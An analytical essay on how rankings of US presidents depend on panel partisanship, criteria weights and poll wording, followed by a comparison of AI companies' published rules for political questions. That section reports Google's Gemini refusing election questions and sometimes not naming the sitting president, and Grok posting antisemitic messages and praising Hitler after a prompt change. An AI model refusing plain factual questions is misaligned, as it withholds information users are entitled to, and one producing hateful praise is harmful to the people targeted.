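| Pair | Democrats prefer | Republicans prefer | Break-even share of Democrats | With the 44 others included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Reagan | Biden by 8.2 | Reagan by 32.9 | 80% | 85% |
| Obama and Reagan | Obama by 18.9 | Reagan by 19.0 | 50% | 44% |
| Buchanan and Trump | Buchanan by 9.7 | Trump by 16.9 | 64% | 57% |
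| Lincoln and Buchanan | Lincoln by 78.4 | Lincoln by 79.8 | none | none |
| Biden and Trump | Biden by 60.2 | Biden by 16.3 | none | none |

Obama and Reagan tie on a panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so the 2024 panel ranked Obama above Reagan mainly because most of its members were Democrats. The moderates on that panel also rated the two men similarly, giving Obama 71 points and Reagan 69. Trump finishes last, below Buchanan, only if Democrats make up more than about 64% of the Democratic and Republican respondents. With a smaller share of Democrats, he would move up one place.

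No mixture of Democrats and Republicans reverses the last two pairs, because both parties prefer the same president in each. One figure dominates another when he scores at least as high in every group and higher in at least one, so no choice of weights can reverse the order. The result for Biden and Trump may surprise people, since the parties are so far apart on both men. Republican experts thought poorly of Biden but still rated him 16 points above Trump, in ratings that predate Trump's second term.

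The formula leaves out independents, who were more than a quarter of the panel. The last column of the table adds them back at their actual number and average ratings. They preferred Reagan to Biden, which raises that break-even share to 85%, almost the same as the actual 86%, so a slightly lower actual share would have erased Biden's lead. In the 2018 survey, independents rated Obama, Lyndon Johnson and Kennedy much as Republicans did, and George W. Bush much as Democrats did, so it would be wrong to simply count them as Democrats.

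The shares are also rough because there were only 15 Republicans. If one Republican's preference between two presidents changed by 75 points, the group's margin would change by 5. With a 5-point change in the margin in either direction, the break-even share would range from 77% to 82% for Biden and Reagan, from 43% to 56% for Obama and Reagan, and from 55% to 69% for Buchanan and Trump. The Trump figure deserves the most caution. Brookings' *Comparing Trump to the greatest—and the most polarizing—presidents in US history* reports that Republican experts disagreed widely about him in 2018, while nearly all Democratic experts rated him very low.

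### Giving both parties equal weight

One remedy for a lopsided panel is to make each party count for half of the result. The Federalist Society and the Wall Street Journal tried this in a 2000 survey, but they balanced only the invitations. Democratic presidents since 1857 averaged 0.26 points more than Republicans on the five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lindgren shows that the difference shrinks to 0.03 if Andrew Johnson, a Democrat who ran with Lincoln, counts as one of the Democratic presidents.

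In 2005 Lindgren asked the respondents about their politics and adjusted the averages so that Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning scholars had equal weight. Taranto reported the results for the Wall Street Journal in *George W. Bush is "average," but far from ordinary*. Bush, who had just begun his second term, came 19th of 40 with a rating of 3.01 out of 5. Neither group ranked him near the middle, since Republican-leaning scholars put him 6th and Democratic-leaning ones 35th. Scholars were similarly divided over Clinton (13th among Democrats and 34th among Republicans) and Lyndon Johnson (9th and 31st).

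Equal weighting had much less effect at the top. Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt took the first three places and Reagan came 6th, according to History News Network's *Bush Comes in Average in New Poll on Presidents*. In a review of *Where They Stand*, a book about presidential rankings, the historian Eric Foner granted that conservatives complain "with merit" about a liberal bias among historians, who tend to admire activist reformers. But he noted that the 2005 survey barely changed the top of the list. The top did change in a list by libertarians who judged presidents mainly by whether they cut spending and debt.

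Brookings reweighted the 2018 survey to half Democrats and half Republicans and got similar results. Trump rose from 12 points to 16, and Lincoln stayed at 95. George W. Bush gained considerably and Obama lost ground, but so did Eisenhower, a Republican. When the 2024 averages are reweighted the same way, Obama and Reagan tie at 69.6 and Trump rises to 19.0, ahead of Buchanan at 15.4.

Equal weighting removes bias if Democrats and Republicans are biased to the same degree in opposite directions, and there is some evidence that they are. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled the results of many studies of partisan bias, the tendency to judge information more favorably when it suits one's own side. The average strength of the bias, expressed as a correlation, was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But these were not studies of presidential scholars,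 and scholars with equal biases could still share a mistake that reweighting would not correct.

Giving the two parties equal weight also makes the result depend heavily on a few people's opinions. With 95 Democrats and 15 Republicans, each Republican counts as much as about six Democrats. Recruiting more Republicans would be better, if enough of them study the presidency.

An even split is itself a choice about whose judgment should count. It suits Lindgren's question, which was what scholars would think if their politics matched the country's, but it makes less sense if some experts joined a party partly because of what they had learned about its presidents. We can't tell from the surveys how often that happens, because they record an expert's party and ratings at the same time.

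### Academic Republicans and PragerU's respondents

Republican academics rate the presidents more like Democratic academics do than like the conservatives PragerU surveyed, which suggests that party is not the main reason rankings differ. In *More than politics* (February 2026), the sociologist David Weakliem compared PragerU's ratings with those from the 2018 Greatness Project survey. He found a correlation of 0.90 between academic Democrats and academic Republicans, but only 0.77 between academic Republicans and PragerU's respondents.

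The small number of Republicans in the academic survey doesn't explain this. Chance variation in their averages would weaken both correlations, but only one is low. Weakliem left out Trump, Biden, Garfield and William Henry Harrison because each was missing from one of the surveys, so the comparison doesn't show how the groups differ on Trump and Biden.

PragerU's respondents rated Reagan higher than academic Republicans had, but nine other presidents gained more. Coolidge gained most, 25 points on a 100-point scale, followed by Harding with 15. PragerU's respondents also gave higher ratings to 18 of the first 21 presidents, and far lower ones to Wilson, Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Obama. In the 2024 survey, too, academic Republicans ranked Franklin Roosevelt 3rd and Wilson 13th, close to where academic Democrats ranked them.

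Weakliem suggests two reasons. PragerU's respondents are probably more conservative than Republican political scientists, and many are journalists, activists or talk show hosts. In those circles, an account of American history has become popular in which early twentieth-century progressives set the Constitution aside and built an "administrative state" of powerful federal agencies. In that account, Wilson is most to blame and Coolidge gets credit for resisting. Its popularity would also explain why PragerU's respondents rated Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, both Republicans, lower than academic Republicans did.

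This explanation fits the pattern well, but Weakliem did not test it against others. PragerU's instruction to keep adherence to the Constitution in mind could have produced some of the same differences, and seven years passed between the two surveys. Besides party, respondents' professions and what they read also matter.

Party balance also explains little of the change in the academic rankings. Between the 2018 and 2024 rounds, the recent Democratic presidents all rose, and the recent Republicans all fell except Trump, who was already last. The panel became slightly more Democratic, going from about 57% to 62%, while Republicans went from 13% to 10%. But with each party's ratings held at 2024 levels, that shift would have lowered Reagan's score by less than one point, and he fell seven places. Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2024), in *Who experts consider to be the greatest president is changing*,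 attribute such movements mostly to changing values among scholars, whose written comments in 2024 stressed respect for democratic institutions and norms.

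## How do criteria and question wording change the order?

Two experts from the same party can agree on every fact about Lyndon Johnson and still rank him very differently, because one cares most about civil rights and the other about Vietnam. Survey designers also affect the result by choosing which qualities to ask about, how much each one counts and how to label the ends of the scale.

### Criteria and weights

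Lyndon Johnson came 8th of 45 in the Siena College Research Institute's 2022 survey. He ranked 1st for his relationship with Congress and 4th for court appointments, but 39th for foreign policy accomplishments and 35th for avoiding crucial mistakes. His overall place depends on Siena's decision to count all twenty categories equally. A scholar who thinks Vietnam outweighs the rest would rank him much lower without disputing any category scores.

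Which of two presidents ranks higher can depend on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose president A scores 9 out of 10 for domestic policy and 3 for foreign policy, while president B scores 6 and 5. If domestic policy has a weight of *w* and foreign policy has the rest, A's total is 3 + 6*w* and B's is 5 + *w*. They tie when *w* is 0.4, so A ranks higher only for people who give domestic policy more than 40% of the weight. This threshold works like the break-even share of Democrats on a panel. If A scored higher on both criteria, A would rank higher whatever the weights.

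In C-SPAN's *Presidential Historians Survey 2017* (2017), historians rated each president from 1 ("not effective") to 10 ("very effective") on ten qualities: public persuasion, crisis leadership, economic management, moral authority, international relations, administrative skill, relations with Congress, vision, pursuit of equal justice, and performance within the context of the times. C-SPAN's academic advisers recommended these qualities for the first survey and reassess them before each new one (C-SPAN, 2021).

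Siena's list is more about the person and includes background, imagination, integrity, intelligence, willingness to take risks and luck. Luck therefore counts for as much as handling the economy, which helps Reagan (3rd for luck) and hurts Biden (34th). Many people would leave luck out or even subtract it, because they would give a lucky president less credit for the same results. Siena also sorts its categories into three groups. Theodore Roosevelt leads on attributes, Lincoln on abilities and Franklin Roosevelt on accomplishments.

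PragerU's respondents chose how much weight to give each of its four principles, which The Washington Times (2025) lists as adherence to the Constitution, national prosperity, a sound foreign policy and the difficulty of the president's circumstances. So we can't tell whether they ranked Coolidge 4th for his respect for the Constitution or for the prosperity of the 1920s.

An even more unusual list comes from Franklin's Opus, a nonprofit that works on the teaching of American history. Its panel judged how faithfully each president carried out the laws and kept to the Constitution, how far he promoted "liberty and posterity", and how well he led. Washington won with 25.23 points, but Grover Cleveland came second with 25.18, ahead of Coolidge, Monroe and Reagan, according to the McConnell Center (2026) at the University of Louisville. C-SPAN's historians ranked Cleveland 25th in 2021. The center's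 notice is dated April 2026, but the ranking was made for Presidents' Day 2014, as Magness (2014), who took part, described in *Rating the Presidents*. A chatbot that found the notice in a web search could easily present the ranking as new.

Magness's own list suggests how Cleveland could do so well. He put Cleveland first for sound economics, limited government and staying out of foreign conflicts, and put Warren Harding fifth, calling his "do-nothing" reputation a credit. Most scholars count Harding's inactivity against him, so changing the weights wouldn't reconcile their lists with Magness's, because they disagree about whether the same fact is good or bad. Magness ranked Franklin Roosevelt last, and said that the order to intern more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent was enough by itself to put him there. An average of ten or twenty scores can't represent that judgment, because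 a high score for crisis leadership would always offset some of the penalty for the internment.

Franklin's Opus used different panelists from C-SPAN as well as different criteria, and the published scores don't separate the effects of the two. The legal scholar Rob Natelson thinks the criteria matter a great deal. In *Using the Constitution to Re-Rank the Presidents* (2022), he argues that anyone judging an employee should start from the job description, and that the president's is in the Constitution. It covers enforcing the laws, signing and vetoing bills, commanding the armed forces, making appointments and conducting foreign policy, but doesn't mention "vision" or changing America. By this standard, he would move Cleveland and Coolidge into the top 20 and James Polk into the top 15, raise Millard Fillmore to near the middle, and drop Lyndon Johnson into the bottom five.

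It is a good argument against rewarding change for its own sake. But Natelson is wrong to call these criteria more objective, since they require a president to sign "beneficial" bills and conduct a "wise" foreign policy, and people disagree about which bills and policies those are. People also disagree about what it means to respect the Constitution. Natelson takes it to mean keeping the federal government small. When Rottinghaus and Vaughn asked the experts in the 2024 Greatness Project survey what makes a president great, one answer was that great presidents "respect and abide by the Constitution". Those experts ranked Franklin Roosevelt 2nd and Coolidge 34th, so two panels can name the same criterion and still produce nearly opposite lists.

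### C-SPAN's tenth score

C-SPAN's last quality, performance within the context of the times, serves as an overall judgment, and C-SPAN averages it with the other nine. According to a June 2026 essay in the online magazine Public Seminar, this counts the same opinions twice. In the 2017 data, the nine specific scores account for about 98.5% of the variation in the overall one. A historian who admires a president's crisis leadership therefore raises that president's average twice, through the crisis leadership score and through the overall score.

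Public Seminar then ranked the presidents by the overall score alone. With the 2021 data, about two-thirds changed rank, 52% of all presidents by one or two places and 16% by three to five. Carter fell from 26th to 30th and Nixon from 31st to 35th. Trump fell one place, while Obama and George W. Bush stayed where they were.

Double counting causes very little of this movement, although Public Seminar is right that the scores overlap. In C-SPAN's published average, the average of the nine specific scores has a weight of 0.9 and the overall score has a weight of 0.1. Dropping the overall score, which would end the double counting, changes a president's average by a tenth of the gap between those two numbers. Using the overall score alone changes it by nine-tenths of the gap. For example, a president who averages 5.0 on the nine specific scores and gets 4.5 overall has a published average of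 4.95. He would have 5.0 without the overall score and 4.5 with only the overall score.

Most of the reshuffling must therefore come from replacing C-SPAN's equal weights with the ones historians use when they judge a president as a whole. In Public Seminar's analysis, crisis leadership, vision, economic management and public persuasion count for more under the historians' weights than under equal ones, while equal justice and administrative skills count for less. This may be why Carter falls, since experts tend to think better of his character than of his handling of crises.

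The 98.5% also has more than one possible explanation. Historians may form an overall judgment by adding up the specific ones, as Public Seminar assumes, or they may start with a general opinion of a president that influences all nine specific scores. The nine scores predict the overall score, but nobody could tell from Trump's overall score that he did best on public persuasion and came last on moral authority and administrative skills. The figure therefore doesn't support the essay's claim that the categories add little once someone knows the overall score.

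Public Seminar proposes that C-SPAN base its main ranking on the overall score and use the nine others to explain it. Historians would then choose the weights, as they did in the Schlesinger polls, and readers wouldn't see them. Readers can at least see C-SPAN's equal weights, though few people would argue that relations with Congress matter exactly as much as equal justice.

### How reputations change without new facts

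Jackson fell from 13th to 22nd in C-SPAN's surveys between 2000 and 2021, and from 9th to 21st in the Greatness Project's surveys between 2014 and 2024. Historians already knew that he had driven Native Americans from their land, but Smithsonian magazine's *Who Were the Best and Worst Presidents Ever* suggests that they may be taking it more seriously.

Grant moved the other way, from 33rd in 2000 to 20th in 2021, according to the Concord Monitor. The Washington Post's Gillian Brockell attributed this partly to several sympathetic biographies that gave him more credit for Reconstruction, the effort to rebuild the South and secure the rights of freed slaves after the Civil War. Some of the facts may have been new to the raters, even if not to specialists. Lindgren suspected that most scholars rate Grant on received wisdom, and a widely read biography can change that quickly.

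Wilson dropped five places in the Greatness Project's surveys over the same ten years, and Siena also lists him and Jackson among the presidents who have fallen since 1982. Magness and Natelson both dislike Wilson's expansion of federal power, but they also cite his racial policies, such as segregating the civil service. Either complaint lowers his average, though scholars on the left may care more about his racial policies and scholars on the right more about federal power.

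Rottinghaus and Vaughn attribute most such movements to changing values rather than new revelations. That seems right for Jackson, but it is an interpretation, because the surveys don't record why respondents changed their minds, and some of the respondents differ each time. Changing values also haven't reordered the whole list. Washington and Jefferson were among at least twelve presidents who enslaved people, and C-SPAN's historians still rank them 2nd and 7th. Edna Greene Medford, a Howard University historian and C-SPAN adviser, said that historians were "still discounting" the significance of race when they evaluated these presidents.

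A president's reputation can also suffer from a comparison with someone who came later. Augusta Free Press' *C-SPAN releases updated historians survey of presidential leadership* reports that another adviser, Douglas Brinkley, thought the word "impeachment" had "probably cost Nixon a few spots" in 2021, and perhaps Clinton too, because historians were comparing Watergate with Trump's impeachment. This is a guess, and the comparison with Trump could as easily have made Nixon look better.

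### "Great", "effective" and "failure"

The Greatness Project does not define greatness beyond labeling the bottom, middle and top of its scale. The historian H. W. Brands has said that great presidents are those who change the course of American history. Cleveland and Coolidge would have little chance of counting as great under that definition, and their admirers value them for almost the opposite reason.

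In the 2014 round, the experts also scored the presidents since Theodore Roosevelt on particular qualities, which gives some idea of what they meant by greatness. Clinton got only 42 out of 100 for integrity but came 8th overall, while Carter was among the top three for integrity and came 26th overall. Two presidents are too few to be sure, but integrity doesn't seem to have counted for much in these experts' judgments of greatness.

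C-SPAN asks historians how effective presidents were, which is different from asking how great they were. A historian who considers Indian removal a crime could still call Jackson effective, since he did what he set out to do, but would probably hesitate to call him great. C-SPAN narrows this difference by including moral authority and equal justice among the qualities historians rate, though it is hard to say what being effective at moral authority means.

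At the other end of the scale, "failure" is hard to apply to a president who barely served. William Henry Harrison died after a month in office, so he had little time to fail. In the 2024 survey he still averaged 26 points and came 41st, below Nixon, who resigned in disgrace and averaged 36. When Rottinghaus and Vaughn asked which presidents were hardest to assess, respondents named Harrison most often, 92 times. Many of them probably gave him a low score because he had done so little they could judge. PragerU left out Harrison and James Garfield because they had served so briefly.

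The other presidents whom experts found hard to assess were difficult for different reasons. Respondents named Garfield 53 times and Fillmore 45, and few scholars study either of them. They named Biden, who was still in office, 36 times and Lyndon Johnson 31 times. Johnson's record is long and well documented, so he was probably hard to assess because his presidency included both a great success and a great failure, as Siena's categories show.

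Experts in the 2024 survey also named overrated and underrated presidents. Kennedy was named overrated most often, with 84 mentions, followed by Reagan with 83. Carter led the underrated list with 64. The same experts ranked Kennedy 10th, which is consistent if they were comparing his record with his popular reputation, as Rottinghaus and Vaughn intended. But "overrated" always depends on whose rating the respondent has in mind. Lindgren reports that in the 2000 survey by the Federalist Society and the Wall Street Journal, Reagan was both the most underrated president and the second most overrated. Some respondents may have thought that other academics underrated him, and others that the public overrated him.

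"Polarizing" is similarly ambiguous. Trump led the list of most polarizing presidents in 2024, followed by Jackson with 74 mentions, Obama with 69 and Reagan with 66. Lincoln appeared 33 times among the most polarizing and 60 times among the least. Both answers are reasonable, since the South went to war with his government, but nearly everyone admires him today. A high place on the list is therefore not evidence that a president was bad.

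Asking experts to name the best and worst presidents separately preserves disagreement that an average would hide. In the 2014 Greatness Project survey, 22 scholars put Reagan among the five best presidents and 11 put him among the five worst. In *The 10 Best—and 10 Worst—Presidents in American History* (2026), a poll of experts by the liberal magazine *The New Republic*, more than one respondent put Lyndon Johnson on both lists. Johnson finished 4th best, and Reagan finished 10th worst. Reagan's ranking is hard to reconcile with any academic average, but a minority of respondents can be enough to put a president on a "worst" list.

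The New Republic's panel also ranked Trump, who is still in office, as the worst president, and some of its experts voted for him twice, once for each term. Experts who judge a sitting president must guess how his policies will turn out. Siena's respondents ranked Biden 10th for court appointments when he had been making them for only a year. Obama averaged 58 points in the 2014 Greatness Project survey, when he had more than two years left in office, and 74 in 2024. Siena's director, Don Levy, said in 2022 that it was too early to know how even Trump's first term would eventually be rated.

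### What pollsters ask the public

People can rate one president highest but prefer another for the office today, so the order can depend on which question a poll asks. In February 2018, the University of Virginia's Center for Politics and Ipsos asked the same 1,004 adults both questions about the presidents since Eisenhower. Kennedy had the highest average rating, 6.56 on a scale from 1 to 10, according to the Center for Politics (2018). But when asked which of these presidents they would choose to serve now, 31% picked Obama, 22% Reagan and 16% Kennedy, according to the University of Virginia's *Public Rates Presidents*.

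Other comparisons have to combine polls from different years, so they are less exact, but the differences between wordings are often too large for timing to explain.

Open-ended questions favor recent presidents. According to Edwards-Levy, CNN asked 2,480 adults in May 2026 which president in history they most admired, without offering any names. Obama had 30%, Trump 19%, Lincoln and Reagan 9% each, Kennedy 6% and Washington 5%. Among Democrats, 64% named Obama, and among Republicans, 53% named Trump and 18% Reagan. Gallup used to ask a slightly different question, which president was the greatest. In 2007 Lincoln led with 18%, followed by Reagan with 16% and Kennedy with 14%, according to Gallup's *Lincoln Resumes Position as Americans' Top-Rated President* (2007). Reagan had come first two years earlier, and Gallup linked his surge in esteem to the publicity after his death in 2004.

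Lincoln gets low numbers on these questions because people think of someone else first, even though most rate him highly. In February 2026, 74% of Americans rated him outstanding or above average and only 3% rated him below average or poor, according to YouGov's *Legacies of Presidents & First Ladies* (2026). Forgetting older presidents is only part of the reason, because recent presidents also did well when YouGov (2021) asked people to pick the best from a list of all the presidents except Biden. Obama had 18%, Lincoln 17% and Trump 13%.

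Asking only about presidents since the Second World War removes Lincoln and Washington. Quinnipiac University has asked American voters several times to name the best and worst of these presidents, most recently, it seems, in March 2018. In that poll, 28% chose Reagan as the best, 24% Obama, and 10% each Clinton and Kennedy, while 41% chose Trump as the worst, 21% Obama and 10% Nixon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Voters deem Trump the worst president since WWII*. The sitting president also led the "worst" list in two earlier polls. Truthdig's *Poll* gives George W. Bush 34% in 2006, and Wegmann (2014), in *Obama Ranked 'Worst President' Since World War II*, gives Obama 33%. Reagan came first for "best" all three times. So in these polls recency affected the choice of worst president more than the choice of best, probably because voters have fresh grievances against whoever is in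 office.

Pew Research Center's *Trump viewed as best recent president among No Apologies Right* (2026) has newer numbers for a shorter period. In surveys from November 2025 and January 2026, 36% said Obama had done the best job of any president in the past 40 years, 21% said Reagan, 19% Trump and 11% Clinton. Obama led largely because Republicans split between Reagan and Trump. The four Republican presidents together received 47%, and the three Democrats 49%. The Post Millennial reported that in an earlier round of the question, 41% of Republicans chose Reagan and 37% Trump, while 58% of Democrats chose Obama. A chatbot that named only the winner would make public opinion seem much less evenly divided than it is.

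Gallup (2023) asked Americans whether, looking back, they approved of the job each of nine past presidents had done, and majorities approved of seven. Kennedy had 90% approval, with similar numbers from both parties. The party gap was 69 points for Obama and 79 for Trump, with 91% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats approving of Trump's first term. On average, these retrospective ratings were 12 points higher than the presidents' last ratings in office. Gallup may never update them, since it stopped polling on presidential approval in February 2026, according to Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows*.

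Gallup has also asked how presidents will "go down in history". The table compares the latest answers, from Gallup's *December Wave* (2024), with answers to the other wordings.

| President | Approve, looking back (2023) | Outstanding or above average in history (2024) | Best since the Second World War (2018) | Best of the past 40 years (2025–26) | Most admired, no names offered (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
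| Kennedy | 90% | 70% | 10% | too early to qualify | 6% |
| Reagan | 69% | 54% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| George H. W. Bush | 66% | 28% | not reported | 3% | not reported |
| Obama | 63% | 48% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Clinton | 58% | 34% | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Trump | 46% | 40% | 7% | 19% | 19% |

Trump has the lowest approval of the six but is the second most admired. An approval question counts everyone who finds a president acceptable, so it favors one like the elder Bush, whom two-thirds approve of but hardly anyone loves. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents expected history to call him average, and most people who think a president was average can presumably say they approve of him. A question that allows one choice counts only the people who put a president first, which helps a president with devoted supporters no matter how many other people dislike him.

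Presidents' reputations with the public also change without new facts, as they do among experts. In November 2013, 55% of Gallup's respondents expected Clinton to go down in history as outstanding or above average, but by December 2024 only 34% did. For Trump's first term, the share rose from 29% in January 2021, around the time of the attack on the Capitol, to 40% four years later. Gallup had by then added "during his first term" to the question, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but this small change is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise.

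### Where experts and the public disagree

YouGov's *How Americans evaluate US presidents and first ladies* gives each of 20 presidents a net rating, which is the share of respondents who call him outstanding or above average minus the share who call him below average or poor. Ranking the 20 by net rating and comparing that order with their order in the 2024 Greatness Project survey shows which presidents rank higher or lower with the public.

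| President | Place among experts (of 20) | Place among the public (of 20) | Net rating from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 8 | 2 | +61 |
| Reagan | 14 | 8 | +22 |
| Carter | 17 | 11 | +6 |
| Obama | 6 | 10 | +15 |
| Biden | 12 | 19 | −27 |
| Trump | 20 | 17 | −20 |

People usually cite Kennedy and Reagan as the presidents on whom experts and the public disagree, but the reasons for the two disagreements differ. Party explains much of the gap over Reagan. His net rating is +71 among Republicans and −20 among Democrats. The public has about as many Republicans as Democrats, while the expert panel had six Democrats for every Republican. When the two parties are weighted equally, the experts' ratings of Reagan and Obama tie, which is close to the public's view.

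Reweighting the experts would not help Kennedy. Democratic experts ranked him 10th of all 45 presidents, Republican experts ranked him 14th, and PragerU's conservatives ranked him 18th. The public of both parties thinks far more highly of him than the experts do. Experts may be judging what he got done in less than three years, while the public may be remembering his speeches and his death. In YouGov's tables, 85% of people over 65 rate Kennedy outstanding or above average, but only 50% of those under 30 do. For Reagan the figures are 63% and 29%. If the younger group keeps its opinions, the public will move closer to the experts on both men.

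Biden's gap is the widest in the table and the least certain. The experts rated him at the end of 2023, before he withdrew from the 2024 election, and the public rated him more than a year after he left office. His net rating was −87 among Republicans, but Democrats also rated him much lower than Obama (+49 versus +83).

Many people have no opinion of the older presidents. In the same poll, 41% were not sure about James Madison and 34% about Wilson, compared with 2% for Trump. Wilson's net rating of about −1 is close to Clinton's −3, but a third of the public has no view of Wilson, while almost everyone has one of Clinton.

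## What rules have AI companies and governments set?

The surveys cover presidents such as Lincoln and Reagan, but they can't determine whether a chatbot should report the results, pick a winner or decline to answer. Developers decide most of that, and several publish the instructions they want their models to follow. Few of these instructions mention presidents, so this section applies them to three comparisons: Lincoln and Buchanan, Reagan and Obama, and two candidates in a current race. Experts of both parties rate Lincoln almost 80 points above Buchanan. Reagan and Obama would tie on a panel split evenly between the parties. Nobody has surveyed experts about the two candidates, and voters are about to choose between them.

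### OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave, with sample prompts and examples of good and bad replies. The version dated 27 October 2025 puts the rules most relevant to comparing political figures under the heading "Seek the truth together" (OpenAI, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 and said the existing principles still applied.

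By default, the model should take an objective point of view. It should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and discuss moral ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, "without taking a stance". On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". An answer that gave Buchanan's defenders as much space as Lincoln's would break this rule through false balance, which means presenting a lopsided question as if it were evenly disputed.

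OpenAI makes an exception for questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", which the model should answer plainly. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The correct reply is "Yes", and a reply about how complex the question is counts as a violation.

OpenAI also calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". The model may still decline to name a winner, but it has to discuss the two presidents. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that it pick a side, the model flips an imaginary coin and announces the result. That would be a reasonable way to handle "Reagan or Obama, one word only", because a coin toss can't be mistaken for a judgment the way an unexplained "Obama" would be.

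A few examples involve leaders or candidates. If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write it but mention the millions of deaths. It should also write a speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice in an election, if the speech is for a general audience. The user chose the side in both cases, so the model isn't giving its own verdict. The model must not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or demographic group. In another example, a 41-year-old father who is leaning toward Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer him relevant information and the general arguments that Candidate Y's supporters make. It would violate the rules by flatly refusing or by saying that X would be terrible.

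Businesses and users can override OpenAI's objectivity default, but not its ban on targeted persuasion. In one example, a business instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. A partisan website could therefore have an OpenAI model call Reagan the better president, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such an instruction. However, OpenAI wants to keep outside customization from slanting ChatGPT itself.

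OpenAI justifies neutrality by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that this may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it trains models to follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society because it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that trained its model to pick the better president would be making much the same kind of judgment about politics.

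OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". This goal doesn't require ChatGPT to praise both parties' presidents equally. Experts rated Biden above Trump in 2024, as did the Republicans among them, so an unbiased account of those ratings has to favor Biden.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. The essay *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* observes that Anthropic mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values in the document, and it quotes the passage on politics. According to that passage, Claude should lean toward giving "balanced information" on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, should not usually volunteer "unsolicited political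 opinions".

Anthropic had published much the same rules in November 2025, in a statement on political even-handedness. It also asked Claude to be accurate on any topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic argued that people don't want a chatbot to patronize them or push an opinion on them, and that a model fails to respect their independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments at all.

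The word "unsolicited" leaves out users who ask whether Reagan was better than Obama, because they have asked for an opinion. Anthropic partly covers this case in its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation in Anthropic's own apps. In the prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic told Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on political topics that people are still debating, and to give a fair overview of the existing positions instead. Claude didn't have to deny having an opinion. If a user demanded a one-word answer about a contested issue or person, Claude could refuse the format and explain why.

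Fortune (2025) reported further guidelines, such as using neutral terms and passing the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position in a way its supporters would accept as their own. Anthropic also trained Claude not to sway users on "high-stakes political questions", which presumably include whom to vote for.

Anthropic's rule doesn't specify whose agreement is needed for a consensus, which matters a lot when comparing presidents. Academic Democrats and Republicans both rank Franklin Roosevelt near the top, but PragerU's respondents put him 20th. Academics therefore agree that he was a great president, but there is no consensus if prominent conservatives are counted as well.

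### Google and xAI

Google has relied more on declining to answer. In December 2023 it announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, as a precaution before the 2024 elections. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini was still turning away questions about elections and political figures, and sometimes would not name the sitting president. Such a restriction is easy to apply evenly to both parties, but it withholds plain facts. The restriction must have missed some questions, because three months later Gemini ranked five presidents on antisemitism. For opinion questions in general, Google's 2025 guidance was that Gemini should give a range of views if the user had not shared one.

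xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025 and has changed them often. In early July it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Later that month it told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk. Another version from 2025 let Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and look for a nonpartisan answer instead.

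Grok gave its two answers about Trump, one favorable on antisemitism and the other unfavorable overall, around the time of the July changes, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

### The rules applied to three comparisons

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln or Buchanan | Verdict allowed if there is no valid opposing view | Verdict allowed, since hardly anyone still debates it | Range of views, if the restriction on political figures does not apply | Verdict allowed |
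| Reagan or Obama | Report of views | Report of views; may refuse a one-word answer | Range of views or declining | Left to the model, if nonpartisan |
| Two current candidates | Information and each side's arguments; no tailored persuasion | Balanced information, no persuasion | Declining | Left to the model, if nonpartisan |

OpenAI's text doesn't quite settle whether a model should say plainly that Lincoln was a better president than Buchanan. The rule depends on whether a valid opposing view exists, not how many people hold it. Some libertarians have serious objections to Lincoln's use of wartime powers, but hardly any of them would prefer Buchanan, who let the country drift toward civil war, so the exception for plain answers seems to apply. A direct comparison can be easier to answer than "Was Lincoln a good president?" because the objections to Lincoln don't show that Buchanan was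 better.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both suggest that a model asked to compare Reagan and Obama should report the views people hold. In OpenAI's closest example, which is about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model gives the arguments on each side and names the considerations to balance. The difficulty is deciding how much attention to give each man. A model that does this according to "level of acceptance" first has to choose which survey measures it. Obama leads Reagan when Pew asks who did the best job of the past 40 years, but Reagan leads when Gallup asks people whether they approve of each president in retrospect.

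None of the four companies tells its model to recommend a candidate in the current race, though xAI's instructions come closest to allowing it. In practice, Google and OpenAI disagree about whether to discuss the race, since Google restricted the subject and OpenAI treats avoiding it as a fault. OpenAI's approach is more useful to a voter who wants to know where the candidates stand on inflation or abortion, but the model must then describe local candidates fairly when its only source may be their own websites.

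### The federal order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the principles.

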